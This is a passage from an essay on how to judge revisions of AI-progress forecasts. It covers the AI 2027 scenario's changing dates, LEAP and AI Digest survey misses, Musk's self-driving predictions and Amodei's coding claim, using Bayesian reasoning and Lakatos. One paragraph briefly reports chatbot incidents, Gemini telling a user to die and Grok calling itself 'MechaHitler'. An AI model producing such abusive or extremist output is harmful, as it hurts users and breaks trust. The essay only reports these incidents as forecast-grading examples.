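A small change in probability can also move the median date by years. If a forecaster gives about a 3% chance of arrival in each year near the median, lowering the chance of arrival by the original median date from 50% to 45% moves the median almost two years later. That revision is tiny by the tournament's standards, but newspapers would report it as a two-year delay.

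In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, and 38 of their 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Readers therefore can't use short-run accuracy to decide which side to believe about the long run. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

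Habits that don't depend on quick feedback, such as checking how often similar things have happened and rereading the question, probably transfer best to long-range forecasts. Nobody has shown that revising a forecast of 2035 every month makes it more accurate.

### What forecasters got wrong in 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. He concludes that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His sources mostly support this comparison.

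The biggest exception is a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
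| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents were very accurate on two of these benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They were not typical forecasters, though, because half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That half did about as well as those who expected it later.

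Respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else in the table. Many seem to have assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them a starting figure that was some months out of date, though tripling the correct figure would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

The best record of how a fixed group of experts revises its forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research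 Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 on the same benchmark. A commenter on the institute's post counted only 15 problems in the set, so GPT-5.2's 33% would be five correct answers and Todd's 53% would be eight. By either figure, the result experts forecast for 2030 came about five years early, though so few problems are weak evidence about AI's overall ability.

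LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon were little better. In April and May 2026, panelists estimated the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, so he may be using the model's date rather than the date METR published its measurement.

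The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened. To reach the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about 1.2 times in just over eight months, or once every seven months. That was the pace before 2024, so the median expert was forecasting a return to the old trend after two years of faster growth.

Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance by 2040, but they were forecasting an easier event, because AI only had to help substantially. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem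 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

A forecast with a median of 2054 can still give some probability to 2026, so a single early arrival can't show that the forecast was unreasonable. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The main evidence against the forecasters is the number of misses in the same direction. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the misses probably had the same cause, unexpectedly fast progress in reasoning and coding.

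The 2022 tournament shows that forecasters underestimated AI progress before 2025, but did not underestimate progress in every technology. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the outcomes that occurred on three language and maths benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. But both groups expected clean hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they did. Before 2022, forecasters may even have overestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

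Superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses. By spring 2026, their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. They had also revised their general view of AI more than the experts had. LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the 264 people in the two groups who answered both times, 74% gave a second rating within a point of their first.

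That looks slow for people whose benchmark forecasts had been off by years. It might still be right, because AI can pass tests long before it changes society, and a panelist who had always expected a long gap between the two would have had little reason to revise their forecast. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because customers were already paying for AI.

### Halfway between an old trend and a new one

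Todd attributes many of his errors to forecasting a point halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster trend since. He often did this because, in early 2025, he could see that AI progress had sped up but not whether the faster pace would last. In August 2025, for example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

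He also misread the scale of the benchmarks. Scores tend to follow a curve on which rising from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as rising from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first rise as more like one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved.

Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when the best AI system could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. She calculated that the long-run trend would bring the length of those tasks to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

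Starting from five hours, a year of growth gives about 17 hours at the historical doubling time of 210 days, and about 33 hours at the 135 days measured during 2025. Counted in doublings, 24 hours is almost exactly halfway between the two. Cotra is an experienced forecaster who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

Splitting the difference is reasonable for someone who gives both trends equal weight, although the range around the median should then be wide enough to include both. It becomes a mistake when new data favour one trend and the forecaster keeps splitting the difference. Suppose the two trends start out equally likely, and each new model is twice as likely to beat expectations if the faster trend is real. One model that beats expectations raises the chance of the faster trend from 50% to 67%, two raise it to 80% and three to 89%.

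Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast revised after several models beat expectations. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 did significantly better than the author expected. That alone was only a modest reason to revise, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. The post also estimates that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, a five-hour time horizon would grow to 54 hours within a year, well outside the range Cotra had considered likely.

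Opus 4.6 led Cotra to revise her forecast too. Within weeks of her forecast of 24 hours, METR published a very uncertain estimate of about 12 hours for that model's time horizon. By early March, her guess was more than 100 hours. Given the experimental findings, that might look like an overreaction, because such an uncertain estimate is weak evidence.

But she had other reasons. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for computers), each of which might take a person weeks or months. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes about three doublings, at 3.3 months each, so her forecast had moved from halfway between the two trends to only slightly above the fast one.

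### Plans, colleagues and rewards

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when similar projects have always taken longer. In this *planning fallacy*, people picture the steps of the plan and forget how earlier plans turned out. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked students to predict when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 55. Even if everything went badly, they expected to take only 49 days on average.

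The planning fallacy fits the heads of AI companies, who are forecasting their own work. Todd suggests that anything they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The planning fallacy can't explain why outside forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

Colleagues also influence forecasters' dates, and both Kokotajlo and Lifland have given this as a reason for a revision. Such deference is often sensible, since in the 2022 tournament the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

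Forecasters risk counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose three colleagues all revise their forecasts after reading the same report. A forecaster who treats their revisions as three independent signs, each doubling the odds, goes from 50% to 89%, but counting the report once would have given the right answer, 67%. The group's median also becomes less useful, because it no longer combines separate judgements.

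Forecasters may also publish forecasts that differ from what they believe. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied economists whose names, employers and forecasts appeared twice a year in the *Wall Street Journal*. An economist who gains mostly from being right has no reason to misstate a forecast. One who gains from being right when everyone else is wrong has reason to move away from the average forecast, and one who fears being wrong alone has reason to move towards it.

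Economists whose firms carried their own names, and who therefore gained most from publicity, strayed furthest from the average forecast. Their interest-rate forecasts were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from it than those of other economists, while economists at banks stayed closer to it. Economists who remained on the panel for ten years also ended up slightly closer to the average than newcomers. Straying from the average was not a sign of skill. Only eight of the 33 regular participants predicted short-term interest rates better than a forecast of no change, and none did so for long-term rates or the dollar-yen exchange rate.

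Rewards may not be the whole explanation, because bold people may be more likely to start firms. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each person's style, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. Still, these economists faced a public check every six months, while someone who names a dramatic year for an AI milestone can enjoy the attention for much longer before anyone finds out whether the forecast was right.

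Forecasters can also attract attention by changing their minds, at least when they move to a more dramatic forecast. Croxton (2026) put an admission of error, *'I was seriously wrong'*, in the headline of a November story about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

Attachment to a published number is harder to measure. In the Good Judgment tournament, 19% of the average participant's entries repeated their previous forecast. People who did this often were slightly less accurate, even though repeating a forecast took more effort than leaving it unchanged. Some may have been defending their first answer, and others may have thought it was good enough. Revising a long scenario also takes work, which is partly why the AI 2027 team kept its story set in 2027.

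### How experts defend a failed prediction

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from specialists in politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For some predictions, he had the experts state in advance how likely various outcomes were if their own view of the situation was correct, and if a rival view was correct. Bayes' rule then determined how much confidence in their own view they should lose if their predictions turned out wrong. Most lost much less than that, especially those who explained events with one big idea.

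Experts whose predictions had failed defended their original view in several ways. Some argued that the conditions for the prediction had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said they were only early and that events would soon prove them right. Still others said that the predicted outcome had almost happened. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more competent plotters. Experts whose predictions had come true seldom considered whether they had almost been wrong.

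The famous account of failed prediction in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is now in doubt. Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group that expected a great flood and, when none came, began seeking converts more eagerly than before. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the date, and that it soon abandoned its beliefs and broke up. The episode is therefore poor evidence that people cling harder to a prediction once it has failed.

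The defences Tetlock recorded are sometimes correct. "Right but early" is fair if the original forecast left reasonable room for a later date. The driverless-bus forecaster, with a median of 2031, gave a 34% chance that the network would not arrive by the end of 2033. If it arrived in 2034, that forecaster would have been early by an unremarkable amount. A forecaster who had been 95% sure of 2031 would have been right about the technology but badly wrong about the date, and the error would have harmed anyone who had planned around it.

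A forecaster who claims to have been "early" before the network arrives is predicting that it will still arrive, so the claim needs a new date and a probability. The wait is also evidence against that prediction. In the forecaster's own table, the chance of "never" rises from 5% to 20% if there is still no network at the end of 2035.

"It almost happened" can also be a good argument, because a near miss is evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast and a slow view of driverless buses, and assigns these chances to the possible outcomes by the end of 2028.

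| Outcome | On the fast view | On the slow view | Chance of the fast view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network arrives | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Near miss | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Nothing close | 10% | 85% | 11% |

If the buses run without drivers for 29 of the required 30 days before the deadline, the prediction has failed, but the forecaster should now be more confident in the fast view. Someone who knows only that the prediction failed should lower the probability of the fast view to 25%.

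The argument depends on what counts as a near miss, a definition forecasters can easily stretch afterwards. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by little more than one percentage point, so a forecaster who had predicted a vote to leave had good reason to say they were almost right. But those who had predicted that Quebec would vote to stay were almost wrong by the same margin, and they should have become less confident even though their prediction came true.

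## Deciding whether a change moved the goalposts

Some of the experts Tetlock studied had good excuses for their failed predictions, but outsiders can't tell which ones from how plausible the excuses sound alone. They can more easily check how a forecaster treats the old claim and what could prove the new one wrong. Five questions cover most cases.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old claim still judged on its original terms? | The forecaster keeps the old wording in print and accepts the result under it | The forecaster reads new terms into the old claim, or refuses to have it scored |
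| Did the forecaster name the evidence as relevant beforehand? | An earlier forecast lists the measure that later moved the date | The forecaster first mentions the measure when it happens to help |
| Would opposite evidence have moved the date the other way? | Slow progress moves the date later and fast progress moves it earlier | Every result supports the same conclusion |
| Does the forecaster apply the same standard to hits and misses? | Hits get as much scrutiny as misses | Hits count "in spirit", while misses fall under a technicality |
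| Does the new forecast risk being wrong soon? | It includes something that people can check within a year or so | Nothing can count against it until a distant deadline |

Only the question about original terms determines, by definition, whether the goalposts moved. The other four are about habits that often accompany moving them. Forecasters can fail any of those four innocently, so it is better to answer each question separately than to give one verdict on the whole revision.

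The question about opposite evidence is based on Bayes' rule. Suppose a driverless bus trial fails and the forecaster becomes more confident of a network by 2030, because engineers learn so much from failure. That could be right, but only if a successful trial would have made the forecaster less confident. If either result would have raised the probability, the forecaster should have given a higher one before the trial.

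### Progressive and degenerating changes

The question about risk comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he argued that scientists seldom abandon a theory when one of its predictions fails. They keep its central claims, which he called the hard core, and change one of the assumptions around them. He thought this was often reasonable. He called a change *progressive* if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if it only explains away the failure.

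By the 1840s, for example, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, without an extra planet.

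Forecasters can make either kind of change. After a failed trial, the bus forecaster might add two years and say only that the software wasn't ready. Or they might say that the software fails in snow, so at least two warm cities will have networks by the end of 2029. The second explanation includes a new prediction that could prove the forecaster wrong.

The usual objection is that Lakatos's distinction is much easier to apply in hindsight. In 1860, Vulcan looked about as promising as Neptune had before Galle found it. Lakatos also set no limit on how long scientists could persist with a failing programme, because some programmes recover. Paul Feyerabend argued that people can't use a standard without a time limit to decide what to do now.

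The objection applies to only half of the test. Readers can check whether a revision makes new predictions on the day it comes out, even though they have to wait to learn whether those predictions come true. Forecasters can supply the missing time limit by giving each prediction a deadline.

### The dispute over the title of AI 2027

In November 2025, Marcus treated Kokotajlo's later date as the official postponement of the scenario. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled. Kokotajlo replied that the team's dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

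Other critics objected to the title. One found it odd to name the forecast after 2027 when the forecasters' own medians for a superhuman coder were 2028 or later, and cautioned that events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Another thought the forecasters had given up the credibility they would have had in 2027 for short-term attention.

The authors had disclosed from the start that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" and that their median for AGI was somewhat later. A commenter on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quoted this from the scenario's first footnote. Lifland told one critic that every author had given a superhuman coder at least about a 20% chance of arriving by 2027, and Kokotajlo had given it nearly 50%. He also conceded that they perhaps should have set the story later.

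Kokotajlo later said the team would probably have chosen another title if one of these critics had complained before publication. In the team's survey on the name, his favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". He now thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the published title. One reader defended that title, saying the alternatives would have attracted less attention. Another doubted that it mattered much, arguing that nobody would hold it against the authors if AI was clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved them from criticism otherwise.

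The title was a poor summary of the forecast from the start, so the authors didn't move a goalpost when they later said their medians were different. Marcus was right that Kokotajlo's date had moved, but the footnote shows that the authors had not been confident of 2027. Still, a government adviser shouldn't need to read a footnote to learn that the lead author expects a later year than the one in the title. The authors communicated badly, and some of them have more or less said so.

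### The AI 2027 revisions, question by question

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues has been judged on its original terms. The published text is still online, with later additions marked, and Lifland and Kokotajlo went through its predictions for 2025 almost line by line. One prediction was that AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed to a footnote that limited the prediction to behaviour that users had not deliberately prompted. This did not move the goalpost, because the footnote was part of the original scenario. They still listed the episode as a potential counterexample, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour.

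The group's forecasts of separate milestones pass less clearly. Its headline dates in 2026 were for different milestones from the superhuman coder milestone it used in April 2025, so readers must convert between them before judging the old medians.

The forecasters had named most of the evidence beforehand. Their April 2025 model used METR's time horizon, and their scenario defined a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which is close to what METR estimated in November 2026. In February 2026 they listed company revenues among the measures they would track, and by August revenue was one of their three methods. But they had not listed two things that influenced Kokotajlo, his conversation with Ryan Greenblatt and his impression of Opus 4.6. This is a mild failure, since no forecaster can foresee every useful piece of evidence, but it means outsiders can't check whether a disappointing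 model would have affected him as much as an impressive one.

The group responds well to opposite evidence, since its dates moved later when progress seemed slow and earlier when it seemed fast. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why they counted some AI company researchers' expectation that AI would soon automate AI research as weak evidence that it would. If nobody at those companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. The main reservation is that the model's forecast moved later during 2025 mostly because the group repaired the model, so that change is little evidence of how the group responds to bad news about AI progress.

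It is harder to judge whether they apply the same standard to hits and misses. They were strict on the numbers, preferring the averaging method that gave them the lower score. They admitted that the race between the top American companies was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. They also took little credit for describing how companies train AI systems, since the description was already true when they wrote it.

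They were more lenient with some of the qualitative predictions. For example, they had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. They judged this correct in spirit, although they didn't think people had used agents there especially often. No outsider took part in the grading.

An exchange on the blog Second Thoughts raised a more serious problem. The blog's author argued that AI's help with AI research was the most important part of the forecast and was far behind schedule. Kokotajlo replied that this was mainly because the group had lowered its starting estimate. Lifland added that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the group's figure for it was an educated guess. Both replies are reasonable, but if the group has to guess the result as well as the prediction, its grade for that measure is weak evidence in either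 direction.

Todd also offers some outside evidence, noting that the largest AI company in the AI 2027 scenario has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On that measure, even AI 2027 predicted slower growth than occurred.

A hit and a miss can change a forecaster's reputation by different amounts even when both are judged by the same standard. Suppose one forecaster gave a superhuman coder a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 2%. If it arrives, the odds that the first forecaster had the better view rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall by only about 18%, because the two forecasters gave that outcome similar chances, 80% and 98%. AI 2027 can therefore earn some credit if AI takes off in 2027, even though a quiet year wouldn't refute its April 2025 forecast. But that credit doesn't justify claiming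 that the takeoff was expected all along, which the "After All" in the title of the same team's November 2026 post suggests.

The November 2026 forecast is also risky enough to pass. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so they could turn out to be wrong within 13 months. The forecast would be riskier if outsiders could more easily tell whether the milestone had been reached, but they may not know which researchers a company would rather keep. The January 2026 forecasts were less risky because their medians were years away, although the authors planned to revise them every quarter.

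Critics on Second Thoughts doubted that anyone could test the central claim early. The blog's author thought that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier change would predict much the same things until AI is very advanced. One commenter saw the scenario as a fairly ordinary story until early 2027 followed by a huge leap, and argued that getting the first part right is no evidence for the second. Lifland thought there would be earlier evidence, but that it would need careful interpretation and people might fail to update on it. A reader of the February grading pointed out that nobody can grade claims that an AI system is aligned until something goes wrong. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that vaguer predictions are more likely to be true, but he thought specific ones were worth making even when each was unlikely.

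In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the AI 2027 forecast is that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and the dates are among the assumptions around it. METR's report supports the hard core, but it also counts against the model the group was using to set its dates, because the speed-up came much sooner than that model predicted. A critic could fairly complain that the group treats fast progress as confirmation and slow progress as a reason only to change the dates. That will be harder to defend if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher or a deliberate slowdown.

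### Musk's driverless Teslas

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been predicting dates for driverless Teslas for more than a decade. In the table, "FSD" is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software, and "level five" is the industry's term for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

| Said in | Musk's wording | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
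| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| February 2019 | "feature complete — full self-driving — this year" | 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis" | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a human | 2021 | Missed |
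| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Service began with a safety monitor in each car |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | Nowhere near by early December 2026 |
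| December 2026 | Driverless systems working "everywhere on Earth next year" | 2027 | Open |

Musk passes the test of risk more clearly than anyone else in this section, because most of his forecasts are specific and come due within two years. But Lakatos also required some of the new predictions to come true. A forecaster who makes risky predictions every year and is nearly always wrong isn't worth relying on, even though the predictions are easy to check.

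Elon Musk has had partial successes. By November 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without a human supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. He could reasonably say that he predicted a limited service too early, but he had predicted much more.

Judged on their original terms, Musk's forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2023 he acknowledged that he had been wrong before and might be again, which is more than many forecasters do. But his target keeps changing. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Tesla had both moved its date for customers' own cars and narrowed the goal, so that the cars would drive themselves only as part of the Robotaxi fleet, inside its service areas. Six weeks later, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) described Musk telling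 shareholders he was 99% confident that it would work worldwide. Ehsan treats this as Musk's personal forecast, separate from the company's guidance. Anyone judging Musk in 2028 will need to know which of the two claims they are judging.

Tesla has also avoided having some of the claims judged. Investors sued over Musk's statements about when autonomous Teslas would arrive, but in September 2024 a judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. That may be right in law, but a forecast that vague shouldn't get credit when part of it comes true.

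Musk often adds that cars will need approval from regulators. trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports this caveat for the December forecast too. He has given similar caveats since at least 2016, so he didn't invent the condition after missing a date. The need for approval can excuse a late launch in a country where the software was ready, but it does little to excuse a demonstration drive that never took place or software that still needed a person watching it.

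Musk's forecasts fail the question about opposite evidence. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that from 2015 to 2025 Musk put full autonomy about a year away almost every year, and suspected the heads of other technology companies of doing the same. Repeated misses should lower a forecaster's confidence as well as move the date, but Musk said he was certain in February 2019 and 99% confident in December 2026. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that Musk has a 99% chance of being right when he sounds certain, and thinks that if this is wrong, the chance is 20%. A single miss should lower that 90% to about 10%.

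He also does poorly on naming evidence beforehand, because in these statements he gives a date but no measurement that would lead him to change it. If he had said how many kilometres a car should drive between human interventions by each year, observers could have anticipated the delays.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". The six months ended in September 2025. He thought AI might be writing essentially all of the code within a year, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

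In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Whether that counts as success depends on whose code he originally meant. He had not limited his March forecast to Anthropic or its partners, and most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. On that reading, the forecast was wrong, and his later defence narrowed the claim. If he had meant only companies like his own, he should have said so when he made the forecast.

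The share of code written by AI also depends on what counts as written. Suppose a team adds 1,000 lines to its product in a week, and AI wrote 700 of them. The team also uses AI to write 4,000 lines of temporary scripts, which it runs once and deletes. AI wrote 70% of the code the team kept and 94% of all the code the team produced. The share would change again if the team didn't count AI-written lines that a person later rewrote. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, used another measure in April 2025, when he said that well over 30% of the code Google's engineers were submitting involved accepting AI suggestions.

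Amodei's forecast passes the test of risk because six months is a very short deadline, but he didn't specify a measure, so it fails the test of naming the evidence. It also does badly when judged on its original terms, unless the listener accepts the narrow reading. One would expect the forecast to come true first at the companies that work most closely with Anthropic, so a fair count of hits and misses would also include companies that use AI less. A single forecast can't show whether slow progress would have moved his date later. If AI came to write 90% of the world's code after September 2025, he would have been right about the direction but too early.

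Anthropic made a better-specified forecast in the same month. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The Redwood post was sceptical and proposed a more precise, testable version of the prediction. Even under the original wording, Anthropic couldn't fairly claim that success in mathematics and programming alone met the forecast, because it wrote "most disciplines" and named biology and engineering.

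### Tests that machines passed

Sceptics about AI can move goalposts too, by treating a task as proof of intelligence and then dismissing it once a machine succeeds.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and not be only a chess player. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a full match against Kasparov the following year.

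Hofstadter kept his original terms and said openly that he had been wrong to think chess required general intelligence. His new view was also sensible, since Deep Blue's lack of other abilities was direct evidence for it. He would have moved the goalposts if he had claimed that he never thought chess mattered.

Another case is the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an improvement on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In Levesque's test, the machine reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what "it" refers to. Each sentence is paired with another in which a changed word changes the answer, as when "big" becomes "small". Levesque argued that anything that answered such questions correctly would very probably be behaving in a way we would call thinking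 in a person.

By 2019, language models were scoring about 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Marcus, Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern and others accepted that machines had beaten the test, which Davis and Morgenstern had helped to develop. They did not conclude that the machines had common sense.

The sceptics' reply that the test had turned out to be a poor measure had independent support at the time. The WinoGrande project built a larger set of similar questions and removed many that a model could answer from word associations alone. The best systems scored between 59% and 79% on it, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94%. Later models did much better on these questions too, so a sceptic would need newer evidence to make the same reply about those models.

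When a machine passes a test of common sense, a sceptic should usually change their view of both the machine and the test. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine has common sense and an 80% chance that the test is good. If the machine has common sense, it has a 90% chance of passing. If it doesn't, it has a 2% chance of passing a good test and a 60% chance of passing a bad one. After a pass, the sceptic should raise the chance that the machine has common sense from 10% to 42% and lower the chance that the test is good from 80% to 41%. A sceptic who only loses confidence in the test is ignoring evidence that the machine has common sense.

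Forecasts by sceptics should be judged the same way. According to Todd, in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent advances in mathematics, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so Marcus's dismissal was clearly wrong. He could still argue that a machine can solve hard mathematical problems without having general intelligence, but that is a different claim and doesn't make his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast correct.

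Marcus does better on risk. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He listed five tests, such as understanding a film and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and would lose if machines passed at least three. By choosing the tests in advance, he made it hard for himself to dismiss them later. His November 2025 article set another short deadline, predicting that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but he did not define AGI there.

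The same article is weaker on evidence against its position. Marcus cited Kokotajlo's move to a later date as a sign that even an aggressive forecaster now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier. If Marcus counted the first revision as evidence for his view, he should count the second against it.

### When a milestone deserves a new definition

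A forecaster is sometimes right to redefine a milestone. The old wording may have been too vague to show whether the milestone had been reached, or a measure may no longer track the ability that people care about. A better target may also become clear as the technology develops, as when the AI 2027 group replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder.

Forecasters who redefine a milestone still have to report on the old one. If its date has passed, they should say whether the old forecast was right, and if it hasn't, they should give their current forecast for it. They should also say how much of the new date comes from the new definition. It helps to ask whether they would have redefined the milestone if the result had gone the other way. If a bus forecaster decides only after the city lines open late that rural lines matter, the answer is probably no.

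The redefinition of "planet" shows why a better definition can't settle an old forecast. In July 2005, astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an object beyond Neptune that they thought was larger than Pluto, and NASA called it the tenth planet. In August 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded both. Someone who had predicted in 2004 that astronomers would find a tenth planet by 2010 would still have had a strong claim to be right under the ordinary usage of 2004. Astronomers had good reasons to change the definition, but a rival who had bet against the discovery couldn't use the new definition to claim a win.

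## Publishing and scoring forecasts so that revisions can be checked

Many arguments about the AI 2027 revisions would have been shorter if the forecasters had written down a few more things in April 2025. A forecaster should finish the first seven of the nine steps below before any evidence comes in.

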